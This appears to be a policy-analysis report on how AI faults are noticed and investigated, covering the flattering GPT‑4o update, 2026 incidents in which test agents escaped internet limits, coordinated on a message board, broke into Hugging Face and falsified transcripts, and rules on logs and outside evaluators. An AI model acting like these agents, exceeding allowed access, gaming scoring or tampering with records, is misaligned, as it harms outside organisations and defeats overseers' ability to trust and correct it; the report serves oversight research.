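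Neither method would have caught the rewritten test in the invoice repair. The manager could not have judged the edit, and auto mode would have allowed it because it was inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts such edits partly because people can review them afterwards. To do that, the shop would need a programmer who reads changes to tests.

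## Incident reports: who noticed, and how long it took

Experiments with planted faults measure how many errors people miss, while incident reports can show who noticed a real fault, which record revealed it, and how long that took. The most precisely dated cases are a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025 and a series of break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during tests in 2026.

### The flattering GPT‑4o update

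On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It finished the rollout the next day and spent the weekend watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It published a first explanation that week and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

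OpenAI did not announce the change because it expected it to be subtle, but users noticed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the case, describes their complaints. It also cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it gave. OpenAI doesn't say whether such complaints or its own data were decisive.

Even earlier, some of the experienced staff who test each new model by talking to it before release said this one felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. A trial with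 a small group of users relied on overall figures, such as ratings and usage patterns, which were not detailed enough to reveal the problem.

OpenAI relied on good metrics over a few testers' impressions. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was people's judgement. The three-day delay is counted from general release. The first people to sense a problem did so earlier, by talking to the model, but OpenAI does not say when.

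### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on keeping the agents off the internet. On 8 July, agents got around the internet restriction through a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems.

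Hugging Face noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and that connecting those signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By then the agents had been inside for roughly two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

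Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned of its own part through a separate alert. On 19 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems. By then, agents had taken over some of those systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

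iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI's dates agree: it made the connection seven days after the breach ended and nine days after it began. OpenAI's transcripts contained mentions of Hugging Face throughout, so it could have made the connection much sooner if somebody had been reading them.

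### Warnings before the breach

People at OpenAI had already seen parts of this behaviour. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

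On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July.

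Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Yet responders had noticed the agents' behaviour and had a largely correct explanation for it on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. They did not treat it as a reason to stop, and the testers' doubts about GPT‑4o were similarly not treated as one.

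OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its earlier chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, not on research and testing. The claim that the new system would have caught the incident is plausible, because the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scoring system. However, OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, and gives no false-alarm rate. The company now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

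### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In each, a Claude model working on an exercise had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access.

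The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic found them roughly three to four months later. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

Another organisation's software reacted to one incident much sooner. Claude had published a harmful package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems. The removal did not lead anyone back to the test, and Anthropic later had to explain the incident to PyPI's team.

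Occasional reading would probably have missed the problem. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic had the advantage of looking for something specific, a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed off, and found in about a day what had been in its records for months. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

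### Comparing the delays

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first, and from what | When the developer understood it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT‑4o update | Release on 24–25 April 2025 | Testers, from conversation, before release (date unknown); then users | 27 April | Week of 28 April; in more detail on 2 May |
| Message board used by OpenAI's agents | From 12 May 2026 | An internal team watching an agent, around 26 May | Unknown; leaders did not grasp it in early July | By 26 August |
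| Agents' control of OpenAI's package service | From 26 June 2026 | Responders, while investigating the service's crash, on 5 July | 5 July | By 26 August |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, from security signals, by 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Agents' takeover of OpenAI research systems | 19 July 2026 | OpenAI, from a security alert the same day | 19–20 July | By 26 August |
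| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests | Earliest in April 2026; other dates unknown | Anthropic, from transcripts, on 23–24 July; PyPI had removed one package after about an hour | 24 July | 30 July |

These dates do not show that people notice faults faster in conversation. Hugging Face noticed its incident within about two and a half days, while OpenAI took three to recognise the flattery. The longest delays came when a developer held the records but nobody was searching them for the problem. How quickly people noticed seems to have depended more on whether those affected could recognise what had happened than on whether the model was in a conversation. Hugging Face had a security team and software looking for intruders, while the organisations Anthropic reached had missed the activity.

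The faults were also very different. The flattery affected a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a rarer fault in chat might take much longer to surface. Break-ins leave traces that security software looks for, but an agent rewriting a test at the invoice shop would not set off a security alarm. A fair comparison would need similar faults in both settings and an estimate of how many went unnoticed.

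Published incidents can't supply that estimate, because they include only faults that somebody noticed and a company then disclosed. They are also connected. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had gone public, so its delay of three to four months might have been longer without the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI would probably have discovered its part in the breach even without Hugging Face's announcement, since its own systems raised the alert on 19 July.

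All the agent incidents happened in training or tests, often with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial agents break into other companies. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. The delays may be more relevant to commercial pipelines than the break-ins are. In these tests, each developer had the agents' full reasoning, which many companies that run pipelines do not get. If developers with that access took days or months to notice, a company with poorer records and no security team could easily take longer.

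The incidents also do not show that agent-oriented models are harder to monitor. GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells commercially, powered about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Most of the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply, so training may have made the behaviour more likely. But the model's reasoning was often explicit, so its training does not explain the late detection. The delays had more to do with which records OpenAI monitored and how its staff responded to alerts.

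### What the logs let investigators establish

METR's investigation is the best evidence that people can reconstruct afterward what agents did. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits in July and August. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. They used these to establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents later joined the attack.

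They could also follow how the attack began. An agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas, and 53 agents wrote 1,188 messages within three hours. Another agent then began coordinating and handed out assignments. In the transcripts, agents gave reasons for joining the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their tasks. Hugging Face separately reconstructed about 17,600 actions. According to the timeline quoted by skybrian-links, it recovered them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox.

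OpenAI used the records to look for a cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. By reviewing only the runs on unsolved tasks, OpenAI could have skipped more than three quarters of the reading and still seen most of the trouble, assuming that each task had about the same number of runs.

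In Anthropic's case, the models' chains of thought showed differences between break-ins that might otherwise have looked alike. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic infers that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but this inference relies on the models' stated reasoning, which may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account.

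Reconstruction on this scale was expensive. Many of the 1,300 transcripts that METR received ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need around 130,000 hours to read them all. METR instead had GPT‑5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and METR found it unreliable. It overlooked a large amount of data in one case, invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another, and summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

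METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it. In a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. This person thought the investigators had worked out the overall story, but that such incidents would probably get harder to understand.

Safety filters also hindered investigators. Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It switched to GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually have taken days. METR ran into similar blocks until OpenAI turned off the filters for it. An investigator without the developer's help would have to find another model, as Hugging Face did.

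The records were imperfect because the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, wrongly believing that a model would read them to check for cheating. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All those it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs, but the published reports do not make this clear.

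Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and none included the time of each action, so METR estimated the times. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Even with these records, the two organisations described the agents' motives differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would do little to prevent similar attacks.

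OpenAI also limited METR's access. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR did not examine the events in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. The dates when OpenAI's staff noticed each warning therefore come from OpenAI alone.

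A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR has itself called for broader investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

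## What rules and published documentation let outsiders inspect

METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI gave it access. Outsiders without such access have to rely on what companies choose to publish and on what the law requires them to record or disclose.

### What developers publish about their agents

The AI Agent Index is a public survey of the documentation that companies provide for their agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers wrote much more about what their agents could do than about safety. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), examined 30 agents in greater depth.

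They started with 95 candidates and applied their criteria as of 31 December 2025. An agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major company, such as one worth at least $1 billion. It had to be a general-purpose public product that people could use without programming skills, which rules out internal agents, tools that only write code, and the frameworks programmers use to build their own pipelines. The bug-fixing service in the invoice example would not have qualified.

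The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, using only public material and the companies' corrections. They did not test the agents. They wrote "None found" where they found no information and "None" where they had confirmed that something was absent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

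| What the public documentation showed | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool records | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

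Information was missing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share missing was higher for business automation platforms (66%) than for chat products with agent tools (44%). The business platforms are also the products most like pipelines that no human follows as they run, since on six of the 13 an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works without any human involvement. For many of these platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

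Companies may run safety tests without documenting them publicly. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Other companies may show test reports only to paying customers. The number of agents whose developers ran safety tests could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 30. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, which shows that Anthropic reports thoroughly but doesn't prove that its tests were good.

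A developer can also be open about training but disclose little about safety. Moonshot published an unusually detailed account of how it trained Kimi K2, but its agent tied for last place in the Index, with information in one of eight safety fields. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, one of the researchers complains that many developers cover the underlying language model but disclose little about the agents built on it. That omission matters because a few sentences in a harness can change how often the same model makes unsafe tool calls.

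### EU duties and what triggers them

The EU's AI Act can require companies to keep records, but their duties depend mostly on the system's purpose. Suppose a retailer buys a service that screens job applicants, built by a software company on a large developer's model. Each application starts a run in which one subagent extracts the applicant's experience, another scores it, and a program sends a standard rejection to everyone below a cut-off. No one types a message to the system or reads the scores.

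Article 50(1) covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. The company that provides such a system must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The screening service probably falls outside this rule because it reads applications but never communicates with applicants. If it emailed them follow-up questions, the rule would apply, but it would entitle applicants only to a notice and wouldn't let them see how the system scored them.

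The duties to keep logs and provide oversight have a different trigger. The Act lists the filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates as high-risk uses, whether or not anyone chats with the system. It exempts some listed uses that pose little risk, but not systems that profile people, as this one does. Three articles then matter most:

- *Article 12* requires a system that can log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works.
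- *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
- *Article 26* makes the retailer assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, tell applicants that it uses the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon if those transcripts were the retailer's logs. But none of these articles requires a person to read every score, and Article 12 does not mention a chain of thought. The retailer might comply with one trained employee who checks a sample of decisions and can suspend the service. The EU's data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where it allows them, applicants can usually ask for a person to intervene.

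Authorities can demand the logs, while the public gets only a description of the system in an EU database. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the system's role in the decision. The Act gives neither the applicant nor an independent researcher a right to the logs.

In the invoice repair, by contrast, the manager types a request and reads a reply, so Article 50(1) applies unless it is obvious to her that she is using AI. But repairing invoicing software is not on the high-risk list, so the Act does not require a log that would show the rewritten test.

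| AI Act provision | Applicant screening | Invoice repair | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): tell people they are dealing with AI | Probably not | Yes, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12 and 26: logs | Yes | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26: human oversight | Yes | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 53: documentation of a general-purpose model | Yes, for the model's developer | Yes, for the model's developer | 2 August 2025 |

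In 2026, legislators postponed the high-risk duties. Those for listed uses such as hiring now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products already subject to EU safety law start in August 2028. Until the duties start, the Act does not require the retailer to keep logs of its screening.

Separate rules on general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market, however customers use it. The developer must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can request documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model. These rules do not entitle the public to see a customer's trajectories.

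These rules may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. A recital to the Act, which guides its interpretation, excludes models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Kwon and Casper identify this kind of uncertainty about scope as one way internal systems can avoid oversight. An internal agent that helps build a commercial model is hard to classify because the public uses the model but never the agent.

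### State laws on internal use and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

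The public does not receive those summaries. It can read the developer's framework and the report published with each new model, which must describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets from both. They do not have to publish a release report for a model that stays inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that rewrites tests or reads private files would usually fall far below that threshold.

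New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither law requires an independent audit, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for one. How much such an audit helps with overseeing agents depends on which records the auditor can open, since an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework could finish without reading any agent trajectories.

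Outsiders can also obtain records through lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a court can compel a company to give internal documents to its opponent, but it can also keep them from the public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

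In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. A voluntary White House accord that month committed six companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but did not specify how.

Outsiders had seen confidential material before. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR non-public information about their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without the company's permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Outsiders can therefore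 learn something important about internal agents even if the underlying records are never published.

The new pledges led to a dispute over who controls publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. OpenAI's own principles, published in September, include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay can protect the public from an open security hole, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response.

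On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, a business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

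Anthropic gives different evaluators different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosafety group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for failures the company's monitors missed. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to public auditing. The terms for Apollo and Transluce can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

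| Evaluator | Time inside | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access announced in October 2026 | Internal tools and systems like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | No prior approval; Anthropic may redact narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo must confirm what employees tell it |
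| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators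 but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the assessors' staff and choose whom they talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Control over interviews seems more serious. Screening staff for conflicts of interest is an ordinary precaution, but an evaluator who can speak only to approved employees may never meet the person who worried about an alert. However, Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which would let readers tell whether it found no problem or was unable to look for one.

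Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident. Reuters reports that this worry influenced their decisions about what to write and redact, although they stood by their findings. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

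How evaluators are funded is also a concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no money from AI companies, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace.

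Employees can help evaluators find the right records, if they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to certain authorities or to responsible people within the company, but does not give the same protection for reports to a private evaluator.

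### Confidentiality, deletion and unreleased models

Even an evaluator with broad access to a developer may learn little about the developer's customers. In the invoice example, the records contain the shop's code and perhaps its customers' names and addresses. The service company may have promised to keep these secret, and METR's agreement with Anthropic allows redactions of customer data. The manager is better placed than an outside auditor because she can require access to the trajectories in the contract, before any run begins.

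If a customer has a zero-retention contract, an auditor has to ask the company that runs the pipeline for its logs. Similarly, Article 26 requires the retailer to keep the logs under its control, regardless of what the model's developer deletes.

Banning zero-retention contract terms would make it harder to protect outside tests of AI models. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's models use zero-retention settings to stop the company from storing their tests. A developer that kept the test questions could train a model to pass them. However, zero retention can also prevent auditors from checking how a model is used.

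Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic may have METR remove certain details of a model's architecture, but a design that does more computation without writing words could affect whether people can read the model's reasoning. METR can still explain publicly what kind of information Anthropic had it remove and whether it agrees with the removal.

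Models that a developer never releases are the hardest for the public to learn about. Transluce can examine at least one such model at OpenAI but cannot publish the results. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal model behaved like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the committee would learn of it, but the public would have to wait for OpenAI or a regulator to disclose it.

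### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues proposed attaching identifiers to agents so that the people and organisations they deal with can tell what they are and whom to contact. At present, websites often can't tell either of these things. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had stable, published technical names and internet addresses that a site could use to recognise them. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

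ChatGPT Agent had the strongest identification in the Index. It digitally signed each web request with a secret key, and OpenAI published a matching key that anyone could use to check the signature. A website could therefore confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature did not show what the user had asked for or whether anyone was monitoring the agent.

Identifiers specific enough to help investigators also reduce privacy. If a person's agent always used the same number, websites could link that person's medical searches, purchases and job applications. Using a new number for each task, traceable only by the agent's operator, would reduce this risk, but investigators would need the operator's cooperation. Websites might also use identifiers to block agents they dislike. Perplexity argues that its agents work like a human assistant and so do not have to follow rules written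 for automated crawlers. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Signing a request takes little effort, so the main weakness is that some agents would not be covered. An agent set up to break into systems would not sign its requests, and a pipeline that stays inside one company may send no requests that an outsider could check. Identifiers are most useful for holding honest operators responsible. They would do little to help applicants discover that a retailer's internal system had rejected them.

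### Shared log formats

Agents already share some technical standards. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, and six supported a protocol for communication between agents. These standards govern how models, tools and agents exchange messages, but not which messages a company keeps. A shared log format could include fields for the time of each action, the agent that delegated it, the permission it relied on and any blocked attempt. An investigator could then follow a task from one company's system into another's, which may not be possible today.

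Storing the records would be cheap. A company that runs a million coding tasks a month, at the average of 3 million characters each that Jyu and colleagues reported, would accumulate about 18 terabytes in six months. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $360 a month. The larger costs would be changing existing harnesses, removing secrets, controlling who can read the files and having people review them.

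A full log also creates a new target for thieves. One way to reduce this risk is to replace private content with a *hash*, a short code computed from the original. An auditor could later confirm that nobody had altered the content but could not recover it from the hash. This protects privacy but makes some audits impossible. An auditor could tell from hashes that the repair subagent's test file had changed, but not that the new test ignored the order of discounts and tax. Nian and colleagues' proof about missing log fields applies here too.

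The applicant-screening service shows how serious this conflict can be. To check for discrimination, an auditor would need the applicants' ethnicity or sex as well as their scores, and applicants may reasonably object to a retailer keeping that information. The retailer could store it separately and let a program compare rejection rates without showing anyone individual records. That would reveal any difference between groups, but an investigator would still need to open a person's record to find out why that person failed.

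### Access for independent researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society, but the AI Act gives researchers no similar right to agent logs. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify safety claims about the risk of losing control of AI. That argument supports access to models and internal records, but it doesn't settle who should be allowed to read a customer's data.

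The privacy objection is stronger for pipelines than for public posts, because pipeline records contain other companies' code, correspondence and decisions about people who never agreed to take part. Researchers could instead send queries to the company, which would run them on its own computers and return only totals. This protects individual records and could work well for counting how many runs had no human involvement. But researchers would have to trust the company's software and its choice of records, unless an evaluator inside the company could check a sample.

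Full access would also be expensive to use. METR's Hugging Face analysis cost roughly $300 per transcript. Finding a one-in-100,000 fault would require a random sample of 300,000 runs, which would cost about $90 million to analyse at that rate. Those transcripts were unusually long, so ordinary runs should cost much less, but a university team would still need to choose a narrower question. The research would also be scientifically difficult, because moving from one model to a system of several agents introduces many more sources of variation, as Anka Reuel of Stanford explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Researchers with every log from one pipeline might still be unable to predict how the same model would behave in another.
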